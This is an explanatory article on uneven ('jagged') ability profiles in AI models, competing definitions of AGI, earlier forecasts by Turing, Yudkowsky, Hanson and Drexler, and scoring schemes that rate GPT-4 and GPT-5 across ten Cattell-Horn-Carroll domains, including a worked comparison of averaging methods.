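# Uneven abilities in near-human AI systems and what "general learning" means

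## What an uneven ability profile is

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now perform at expert level on some tasks and fail at others that most adults find easy. An ability profile shows this pattern by listing a system's level on each of many abilities separately instead of averaging them. Results from November 2026 show an extreme case. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof by computer (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In the same month, *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on short questions about pictures, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. OpenAI's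 GPT-6 Astra did best on the counting questions, solving 27.5% of them with three tries at each. Three people, working independently, had each answered all of those questions correctly.

Claude was not among the eight models, so the peak and the failure belong to different systems. Su and colleagues also removed questions that models already answered reliably, so the 27.5% applies only to the hard cases that remained, not to counting in general. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found that the five best models answered another set of elementary questions correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Failures at simple tasks have become occasional, but they still occur where few people would expect them.

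Results like these bear on three things that arguments about AI often conflate: how high a system scores, how evenly it scores, and how well it learns things that nobody trained it to do. The first two can vary independently. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index of unevenness that would be zero both for a program that performed every task at the same mediocre level and for a system equally far above people at everything.

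Learning is harder to see in a profile, because a profile only records what a system can do at one point in time. Suppose two systems have identical scores on a hundred tasks, but one learned each task from thousands of examples and the other from a handful. The difference would not show in their scores until they were given a new task. An uneven profile also doesn't prove that a system learns badly. A concert pianist who never learned to swim could probably learn as well as most people.

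### Uneven compared with whom

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that nobody is equally good at everything, and that even the average performance of a large group varies from one ability to another. They therefore call a model smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern, and jagged to the extent that they differ from it. The result depends on which people are used for comparison. A model that looks strong at programming next to a sample of ordinary adults may look average next to professional programmers.

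*GestaltBench* (2026), a small comparison, illustrates how different human and model ability profiles can be. It uses twelve families of tasks to test whether models can combine local details of a picture into an overall figure. Human scores clustered, with a median of 67% across the families and none below 37%. Every model scored below 10% on at least six families. Yet the best model beat the human average on one family, 88% to 71%, while people led on another, 89% to 18%. Only seven people took part, so the human figures are rough, but sampling error is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

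Models also correctly answer some questions that many people get wrong. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares people and models on questions about pictures, includes eighteen questions that all eleven strong models answered correctly but at most half of the participants did. Nine of these come from a test of searching large images for small details. The same data are evidence against a single "AI profile", because the models often failed on different questions. Of the 518 questions that at least 85% of participants answered correctly, all eleven models solved 261, and nine or more models failed on only two. Most of the rest were missed by some models but not others.

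Uneven abilities make it hard for users to predict what an AI system can do. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observes that a person's skill at one task is often a guide to their skill at similar tasks. An employer who sees a candidate do calculus, for example, can safely assume the candidate can do arithmetic. Mitchell argues that the same inference fails for AI. Most of her examples are of models that solve a problem in one wording but fail when it is reworded in a way a person would treat as equivalent.

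### Moravec's paradox and the word "jagged"

Roboticists noticed this kind of pattern long before language models existed. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He explained that natural selection has been refining sensing and moving for about a billion years, so people do both without effort and do not notice how complicated they are. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec argued that it is not especially difficult in itself, but feels difficult because people are still bad at it.

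Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested the claim. A test would need a sample of all tasks, each rated for its difficulty to people and to machines. Researchers instead discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing soccer, and tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines, such as searching the web. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Leaving these out guarantees a negative relation between human and machine difficulty. Narayanan adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until object recognition improved sharply around 2012, thanks largely to ideas that already existed when Moravec wrote.

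This seriously weakens the paradox as a way of forecasting which abilities will come next. It does less to weaken the individual contrasts, which are real whatever their share of all tasks. HumanSightBench was filtered in the same way, to keep questions that models still got wrong. Its results show that many such questions exist, but not how common they are in ordinary use. Its detailed scores also suggest that "perception" is too broad a category. GPT-6 Astra solved 83.4% of the questions about fine visual differences and 31.7% in the category that includes counting.

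The current vocabulary comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), which is based on a randomised trial of AI among knowledge workers. The paper describes a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI does some tasks easily but cannot do others that seem about as difficult. On 25 July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" for models that solve complex mathematics problems but struggle with very simple ones. His example was a leading model that wrongly answered which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 paper, replied with a link to it, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traced the exchange for the American Dialect Society's mailing list and thinks the paper probably inspired the coinage.

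The two phrases describe slightly different things. A frontier is a line through a set of tasks, and a worker wants to know where it runs before handing a task over. Karpathy's phrase treats unevenness as a property of the system. By February 2026 the word "jagged" had reached official documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, uses it to describe capabilities with weak points such as miscounting objects in an image, reasoning poorly about space, and failing to recover from a simple mistake in a long piece of work. None of these uses sets a standard for what counts as a "simple" task, but the definition by Morris and colleagues does, by making the human pattern the reference.

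### How a language model is trained and used

The peaks and gaps probably come partly from how developers build these systems. A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, had about 175 billion weights. A model stores what it retains from training in its weights.

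In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network pieces of a vast body of text, each missing its last word, and the network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. In Mitchell's example, "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…", a good model rates "expected" as likely and "grapes" as very unlikely. A separate program then works out which weights contributed to the error and adjusts them slightly to make the actual next word more probable. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples, which for many models also include pictures and sound.

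By learning to predict the next symbol, a model trained by imitation can acquire a real skill, not just grammar, and still blunder. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, illustrates this with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. He writes each solved puzzle as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols, with 16 symbols for the starting position, then one for each move, then a full stop. A small model that continues such sentences correctly is choosing moves, although nobody has told it the rules and it can rely only on regularities in the solutions it was shown.

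Human workers then compare the model's answers, and developers use those preferences to adjust the weights again. For tasks with checkable answers, developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result (for example, by running the model's code or comparing its final number with the known one), and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. Nobody has to write out solutions, so developers can do this on a very large scale, but only where an automatic check exists, which favours mathematics and programming. Morris and colleagues suggest that such training might make profiles more jagged by raising performance on specific goals, though they present this as something to measure, not as a finding. Developers also train many models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which uses more computing power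 when the model runs and helps most on complex problems.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so answering a question doesn't change them. Any information specific to the task has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text and other input that the model can process at one time. A model can still improve within that window. After being given a few worked examples in an invented notation, it may handle new ones correctly, which researchers call in-context learning. The gain lasts only as long as the examples remain in the input. Developers do retrain and update their models, so a product can improve from one month to the next, but this differs from the way an employee can make a mistake on Monday and avoid it on Friday.

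Other software, called the harness, supplies the model's inputs, stores notes and carries out actions such as searching the web or running code. Bengio and colleagues call this "scaffolding" and distinguish the model from the complete system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters. A harness can partly make up for the model's fixed weights by putting saved notes back into the context later.

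This makes it harder to say whether a test has measured the profile of the model or of the whole system. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, favour testing the whole system, because companies often keep its inner workings secret and the parts may be hard to separate. They admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent on being handed a calculator. In their basic method, Morris and colleagues instead compare the bare model with unaided people. This choice can change the result. For example, a model that miscounts the letters in a long word may get the answer right every time if the harness lets it write and run a three-line program.

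### "AGI" and the range of its definitions

The standard name for a machine with general ability is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but the term has never had one settled meaning. Mark Gubrud first used it in a 1997 paper, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. In 2001 Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, came up with the same term for a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. This account comes from Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg.

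The book's definition puts more weight on novelty. It requires an AGI to solve varied problems in varied contexts and to learn to solve problems that it "didn't know about" when its makers created it. The AGI should also understand and control itself to some degree. Most of the later definitions don't include this requirement.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort the many later definitions along two axes. One axis is whether the AI can already do tasks or can learn to do them. The other is the range of tasks: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

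Some well-known definitions of intelligence and AGI differ widely in whether they focus on doing or learning, and in the range of tasks they cover. In 2007, Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, by which they meant every environment a computer could in principle simulate. Their definition focuses on doing and covers the widest range. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that an AGI should match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which also focuses on doing but covers only human mental abilities. OpenAI's charter narrows the range further, to "most economically valuable work". François Chollet instead defined intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and has experienced. Goldfeder and colleagues also focus on learning, and they include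 anything important, even tasks beyond human reach, because they regard human intelligence as specialised.

An AI system with fixed weights could outperform people at most paid work but be unable to reliably count objects in a photograph. It would be an AGI under OpenAI's definition, while its failure at counting would weigh against it under the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues. Chollet's definition couldn't be applied until someone had tested how quickly the system learns unfamiliar tasks. People who agree on all of the system's test scores can therefore still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

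Goldfeder and colleagues think definitions based on learning have an advantage because they come with an obvious measure, the speed of adaptation to a new task, whereas definitions based on doing require an endless list of tests. The advantage is smaller than it looks, because somebody still has to choose the new tasks and establish that they are new to a model whose training text covered much of the internet. The map also leaves out how well or how dependably a system must perform. It would put two hypothetical systems described by Burnell and colleagues at the same spot on its two axes, even though one scores above the median person on all ten of the mental faculties they list and the other reaches the 99th percentile on all ten.

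## Earlier forecasts of how machine ability would spread

The disagreement over whether to define AGI by what a system can do or by its ability to learn is older than language models. Earlier writers on advanced AI also disagreed about how a machine would become good at many things. Some expected researchers to build a machine that could learn in general and would then master most fields. Others expected machines to take over one kind of task after another, with no single advance that made the rest possible. It was also unclear what "human-level" would mean for a machine whose abilities advanced at different speeds.

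### One ability to learn the rest

Turing (1950) introduced the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, and ended the paper by describing a learning machine. He guessed that a program good enough for the game would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to write it, provided they discarded none of their work. He suggested that it would be quicker to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it.

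Turing's plan to build a child machine and teach it only saves work if most of an adult mind comes from education. He thought it did, and compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a child. He expected false starts, with experimenters building one child machine, seeing how well it learned, then changing it and trying again. This resembles evolution, but he hoped it would be faster because an experimenter can often trace a weakness to its cause. He thought each reward or punishment carried too little information to be the only means of teaching, so the machine would also have to take instructions in some language.

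Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", but he didn't know which fields to start with. Many people favoured chess. Another option was to give the machine good sense organs and teach it English as one teaches a child. Turing thought researchers should try both. He admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his views, so his idea of teaching a machine like a child is better read as a research plan than as a forecast.

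The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later offered an argument based on human evolution. He developed it in a dispute with the economist Robin Hanson that began online in late 2008 and continued in a live debate in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges. The two men mainly argued about whether one project's AI could improve itself so quickly that it outcompeted the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Much of this dispute depended on what makes the human brain powerful, and so on whether general ability has a few sources or very many.

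Yudkowsky argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* that people can do things evolution never prepared them for, such as driving cars and doing algebra. Nothing similar existed in the environment where humans evolved, and there has been too little time since then for brains to adapt. The same is true of physics and chess, and largely of farming. On this argument, people can't have a separate inborn ability for each field, so they must have a broader capacity to learn new ones. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. The wiki entry *general intelligence*, which gives a longer version of the definition, adds that humans are "not perfectly general".

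The second step compares humans with chimpanzees. Yudkowsky put the split between the two lineages at about five million years ago, which he thought was too recent for evolution to have built much complex new machinery. The two brains have almost the same areas, though some are larger in humans. Yet chimpanzees do not outperform people in any branch of science because of more relevant experience. He concluded that a fairly small change in brain design had made an enormous difference, and that a machine could cross a similar threshold. Based on what researchers already understood about intelligence, he guessed that they needed about ten more insights as large as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality.

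He didn't claim to know what the small change was. *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue he posted in November 2008, lists several possibilities. For example, learning might build on itself during childhood, or there might be a critical threshold, where "a single missing gear" separates walking from flying. He accepted that the dialogue was an analogy and proved nothing.

The first step is hard to dispute. The second relies on a single case that has another explanation. Hanson thought the main difference was that language let humans pass on what they had learned. No single brain worked out farming or physics from nothing, and a group of people with slightly better brains, isolated in a forest, would still lose to a society with thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky replied with the case of Kanzi, an ape who grew up among people and picked up skills they were trying to teach his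 mother, but who never became a scientist. This shows that access to human culture isn't enough, but not how much of the human advantage comes from better learning and how much from having more to learn.

Even if the argument is right about people, machines may not need a general ability to learn in order to do well in a particular field. People use such an ability to learn chess, but IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997 without one.

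### Ability built up piece by piece

Hanson called the dispute one of "architecture or content". He used "architecture" to mean the basic design of a mind, and "content" to mean everything it knows and all the routines and strategies it can use. He thought content mattered far more, and compared a mind to New York. Someone could lay out a new city in the desert with better roads, subways and pipes, but few people would move there, because a city is valuable mostly for the many people in it doing specific things. He thought a human head held something like a million algorithms, and that programmers would add them to computers gradually.

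Hanson supported this with the history of innovation, in which most progress comes from many small improvements. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, decades before most people used them. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

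Hanson's example from AI was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that could modify itself. It improved for a while and then slowed down. Lenat concluded that it knew too little, and went on to Cyc, a long project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was evidence for his own side, because it had received a great deal of content and still hadn't taken off. Hanson replied that nobody had known how much content would be enough. That is fair, but it makes his position difficult to refute, since any failure can be explained by saying the system needed more content.

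The line between architecture and content is not sharp either. Hanson acknowledged in the live debate that Yudkowsky might use "architecture" for some of what he called content, and said that a million little pieces of architecture amount to content. Their substantive disagreement was therefore about the number of insights. Yudkowsky expected around ten major ones, while Hanson expected a vast number of smaller ones. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Hanson also thinks that human language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, and that intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general.

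Hanson allowed one exception, in which engineers scan a human brain and run a working model of it. The machine would then gain all of the brain's content at once. An almost correct model would be useless, but a correct one would be as capable as the person.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached a similar view through a different argument. He argued that "intelligence" covers two separate things, which he called learning and competence. People call a child intelligent because the child learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because the expert is good at something. If a drug stopped an expert from forming long-term memories, the expert could still solve hard problems and would still seem intelligent. Chollet's definition concerns learning, and OpenAI's concerns competence.

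In people, learning and competence nearly always go together, but AI developers routinely separate them. They can train a system, then release it as fixed software that no longer learns. They can also train one driving system on the pooled experience of a million cars, then send it to every car as a download. Drexler concluded that human learning is a misleading model for AI. He also thought that even a perfect general learner would not be good at everything, because no learner has the time, information and computing power to learn every skill. Turing's child machine would face the same limit, since it could in principle learn any intellectual subject but would know only those it had studied.

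Drexler expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each of which does a bounded task such as translating a text or designing an aircraft part. A translation service might need to know a lot about history and chemistry, but would use that knowledge only to translate. He pictured all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile covering part of it. A request that fell into a gap between tiles would go to a service that develops new services. That service makes the collection general, which is why Drexler (2019) wrote in his slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, that "Automated service development is general intelligence".

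This is a different kind of generality from Yudkowsky's. A collection of services could eventually cover any task, but filling a gap takes data, computing power and time. If developing a service took three months, the collection could handle an unfamiliar problem for someone planning a year ahead, but not for someone who needed a solution that afternoon. Drexler's forecast also differs from Hanson's in pace. Drexler thought progress could become very fast as AI took over more of the work of AI research, even without any single system improving itself.

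### When the weakest ability sets the date

Both sides used phrases such as "human-level", which are ambiguous for a machine with uneven abilities. AI Impacts (2014) considered the strict meaning, a machine at least as good as a human at every mental skill. Because these skills are diverse, the first machine to meet that standard would in practice be much better than a human at many of them, and might seem "very super-human" rather than human-level.

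Suppose a series of AI systems has four abilities, each scored so that 100 is human level, and each score rises by a fixed amount every year.

| Ability | Year 0 | Gain per year | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 14 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | 50 | 25 | 175 | 300 | 400 |
| Writing | 60 | 10 | 110 | 160 | 200 |
| Interpreting pictures | 20 | 8 | 60 | 100 | 132 |
| Learning new skills | 30 | 5 | 55 | 80 | 100 |
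| Average | 40 | 12 | 100 | 160 | 208 |
| Minimum | 20 | varies | 55 | 80 | 100 |

The average score reaches human level in year 5, when the system is far above people in mathematics but only about halfway to human level in learning new skills. The lowest score reaches human level, 100, in year 14, when the other three are 132, 200 and 400. Two people who agreed on every number in the table could therefore give dates for human-level AI nine years apart if one used the average and the other used the lowest score.

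Delays also affect the two measures differently. If learning new skills improved by 2.5 points a year instead of 5, the average would reach 100 about three months later, but the minimum would not reach it until year 28. The results also depend on which abilities are included. Someone who thought a human-level system didn't need to learn new skills would leave that ability out, and the minimum would then reach 100 in year 10.

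Another problem with an average is that a surplus in one ability can cancel a deficit in another. In year 5, the 75 extra points in mathematics partly offset the gaps in pictures and learning. Counting every score above 100 as exactly 100 removes this effect. The year 5 average then falls to about 79, and the average does not reach 100 until year 14, when the lowest score does.

AI Impacts also considered a looser meaning of human-level, in which a machine is "competitive with a human" because its strengths make up for its weaknesses. It noted that people rarely use the term this way because the idea is hard to define. A company may pay more for a microscope than for a worker, but that doesn't make the microscope human-level in any interesting sense. The strict meaning also has a practical drawback, because the effects people predict for human-level AI may arrive before any machine qualifies.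 In the example, a mathematician could face competition starting in year 2.

The AI Impacts argument assumes that abilities improve at different speeds, as Moravec's contrast between checkers and perception suggests, and that the leading ones keep improving after they pass human level. If they stalled there, perhaps because the systems had only human examples to learn from, the slower abilities could catch up, and the first human-level machine might have fairly even abilities. The table also treats the four abilities as independent. If Yudkowsky was right, they are not, because a system that became good at learning new skills (the last row) could use that ability to improve at everything else.

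### What each forecast implies about early advanced systems

Turing wanted his prediction checked by playing the imitation game at the end of the century, but the result would show how well a machine converses, not how its abilities spread. The forecasts by Yudkowsky, Hanson and Drexler are less definite, so checking them takes some interpretation. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky expected an early AI to do arithmetic immensely faster than people while perhaps doing basic science a little more slowly, and to become faster at everything only later, so an uneven profile does not by itself count against him. His claim that general learning ability has a threshold is more open to counterevidence. He said that getting 90% of a human right doesn't produce 90% of a scientist, just as dialling 90% of his phone number correctly doesn't reach 90% of him. This suggests that systems just short of the threshold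 should add little to original science, and that systems past it should quickly master fields for which nobody trained them. Systems that made important discoveries while remaining poor at learning unfamiliar skills would be evidence against him.

If Hanson was right, each new field should need its own knowledge and methods, and progress in one should bring only modest gains in others. The clearest evidence against him would be a single design change that produced large gains across many unrelated fields without adding any knowledge about them. A system that knows a lot about many subjects because it has read what people wrote is consistent with both views. Hanson thought machines would stay far behind unless they could inherit what was in human heads, and Yudkowsky expected an AI to absorb much of its content from the internet. They would disagree about how well such a system would do in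 a field with little human knowledge to learn from.

Drexler claimed that diverse services at a superintelligent level would come before highly capable general agents. He also expected diminishing returns from stretching one system over the whole range of human knowledge, and said it would be surprising if any single network architecture were best at playing Go, identifying faces and translating French. If one trained model matched or beat specialised systems at many unrelated tasks without using them, that would be evidence against his forecast. A product that passed each request to a suitable specialist would fit the forecast, even if it looked like a single system to its users. However, Drexler described his framework as partly a recommendation, so developers could also depart from it by choosing to build something else.

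Researchers can't fully test the AI Impacts argument until a machine reaches human level on its weakest necessary ability. Before then, they can check whether the strongest abilities keep rising past human level while the weakest are still below it. In the table, mathematics does this from year 2 onwards.

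## General as matching people in every mental ability

To check whether a machine has reached human level on its weakest necessary ability, one must first decide which abilities are necessary. One answer is all the mental abilities of an educated adult. On this view, a system is general only if it is about as broad as a person and has no serious gap. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns this view into a scoring scheme, and researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed two related frameworks.

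The case for this view starts with people being the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts. Other standards can include things that nobody would call general. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered treating a system as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

This definition allows no serious gaps because mental work combines abilities. Following a film takes hearing, vision and working memory, and excellent hearing doesn't make up for having no working memory. A missing ability can rule out a whole class of work. Someone who forgot everything overnight might give superb advice in a single meeting but couldn't run a three-month project. In the more recent DeepMind framework, Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks,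 and one with poor social understanding to struggle with complicated dealings with people. They say researchers still need to test these expectations.

People with serious gaps in their abilities are a problem for this view. A blind person would score zero on visual processing but clearly has general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, while Hendrycks and colleagues give vision and hearing together a fifth of their total score. The argument for requiring an ability is more convincing for those that most other work relies on, such as memory and planning, than for any particular sense.

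### A list of abilities from human testing

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The evidence for the theory comes from over a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining many test scores with a few underlying factors. Suppose a thousand people take twenty tests. People with large vocabularies will tend to do well on general knowledge, and people who are good at mentally rotating shapes will tend to do well at picturing how paper will look when folded. If the correlations within each pair of tests are stronger than those between the pairs, the analysis will find a separate factor for each pair. The factors usually correlate with each other, so a second round of analysis can find a broader factor underlying them.

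The result is a three-layer hierarchy, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises. It has more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Most major intelligence tests now follow this design. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the best-validated model of human intelligence, though they also cite published criticism. Those colleagues include the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers.

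They adapted the middle layer into ten domains and left out physical abilities such as touch and movement. They also made storing and retrieving long-term memories separate domains, though an older version of the theory combined them. This split has a large effect on some kinds of average score.

Factor analysis finds the ways people differ. If everyone tested had an ability to the same degree, their scores would not vary and the analysis would find no factor for it, even if the ability were essential. A machine could lack such an ability. The theory is therefore a good guide to how people differ, but it may not cover everything a mind needs.

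The total score that Hendrycks and colleagues calculate adds up one system's points, so it also differs from the general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence with little reference to research on human testing, which already defines it. That definition depends on how scores vary together across many test-takers, so it can't be applied to a single system, though researchers have looked for such a factor across many AI models.

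### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

Hendrycks and colleagues give each domain 10 points, divided among narrower abilities. For example, "on-the-spot reasoning" has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people know or believe, and one each for planning and adaptation. One test of adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person has to work out the rule for sorting cards while being told only "right" or "wrong".

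The scheme is a list of tasks rather than fixed questions. People grade a system by hand, using the examples provided and the best tests available at the time. A system usually has to pass a particular test to earn the points, but passing is not enough, because a company may have trained its model on similar questions. The paper therefore recommends rewording questions or using new ones. This should make the scheme harder to game and slower to go out of date, but it also means two graders can give the same system different scores.

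The published scores are for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Half of the points for culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction, all of adaptation |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Most tasks with sound or images |
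| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | All points for avoiding invented facts, some for fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | All of visual reasoning and scanning, parts of the rest |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, musical judgment, part of voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

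GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4. Ten came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because the graders treated it as unable to handle images or sound. Another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. Long-term memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve.

Hendrycks and colleagues use 100% to represent a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, which is a higher standard than having a college degree. Many educated adults would presumably score lower, though it isn't clear how much lower because the paper doesn't report how a sample of people scored. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that it is 57% of the way to a typical adult.

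The scores also date from October 2025, so they don't cover late-2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' web page for the project still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 2026 paper on human-AI coevolution also used the 2025 scores. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% within a year was unlikely. They named invented facts and continual learning (learning new things over time without forgetting old ones) among the remaining barriers.

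### Strengths that hide weaknesses

A system can sometimes use a strong ability to get around a weak one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and argue that it can make a system look more general than it is.

One example is using a large context window in place of long-term memory. A programmer can paste an entire codebase into the model's input, and the model can then answer questions about the project, but the programmer has to supply the code again in the next session. The paper argues that this uses a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. It suggests that a real solution might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights in response to experience.

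Another example is searching for facts before answering, which developers call retrieval-augmented generation. Search reduces invented facts, but Hendrycks and colleagues think it hides two separate weaknesses. The model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no lasting record of its own dealings with a user. A search engine can make up for much of the first weakness but less of the second, because a database of documents isn't the same as having learned from months of working with someone.

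People do something similar when they keep a diary or look up a phone number, and nobody considers them less intelligent for it. A workaround should be judged by how well it performs on the tasks that the missing ability would normally support. A notes file may work well for remembering an address but poorly for remembering how a client likes to negotiate. A short test might not distinguish the two cases, so a fair test of long-term memory has to include work where notes alone are unlikely to be enough.

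### How to average ten scores

As with any simple average, strengths can cancel weaknesses in the total score. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% overall while storing no long-term memories, a kind of amnesia that would badly impair it. They recommend reporting the ten scores as well as the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the average instead. The proposal uses generalized means, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. For *n* domain scores s₁, s₂, … sₙ, each between 0 and 1, the generalized mean is

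M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but as *p* approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight, and as *p* goes to minus infinity it approaches the lowest score.

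GPT-5's scores are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. They add up to 5.7, so the arithmetic mean is 57%. Multiplying them gives zero, because memory storage is zero, so the geometric mean is zero as well. The coherence measure takes the average of M(p) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1:

C = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

The table compares GPT-5's published profile with a hypothetical one in which memory storage rises from 0% to 30% and all other scores stay the same. Fourati also considers this case.

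| Average | GPT-5 as published | Storage at 30% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 57% | 60% |
| p = ½ | 49% | 57% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 49% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 30% |
| Coherence measure | about 22% | about 54% |

Fourati reports 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. The GPT-5 figure is slightly higher than the one in the table because Fourati uses a total of 58% instead of 57% and replaces every zero with one millionth. That replacement raises the geometric mean from zero to about 15%, and using one thousandth instead would raise it to about 31%. The coherence measure changes much less, which is an advantage of averaging over many values of *p*.

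The coherence score is still very sensitive to domain scores near zero. Raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0% to 1% would lift its coherence score to about 36%. A system with full marks in nine domains and nothing in the tenth would score about 38%, using the same one-millionth floor. Two such different systems are unlikely to be about equally general, and memory probably can't be measured accurately enough to tell 0% from 1%.

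The result also depends on how finely the list divides abilities. If storage and retrieval were a single domain, as in the older version of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, GPT-5 would get 4 of 20 points there, or 20%. None of the nine domains would then have a zero, and the coherence score would be about 54%. Dividing abilities more finely lowers the score. Fourati calculates that using a weighted geometric mean within on-the-spot reasoning would cut GPT-5's score there from 70% to 19%, because of its zero for adaptation. The same method would give a very low hearing score to the many people who can't keep a rhythm or judge music.

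Fourati defends the measure partly by comparing it with ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. A version of GPT-5 solved about 18% of them, which is closer to the measure's 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because the puzzle score and the measure track different things, and a model could become much better at the puzzles without gaining any long-term memory.

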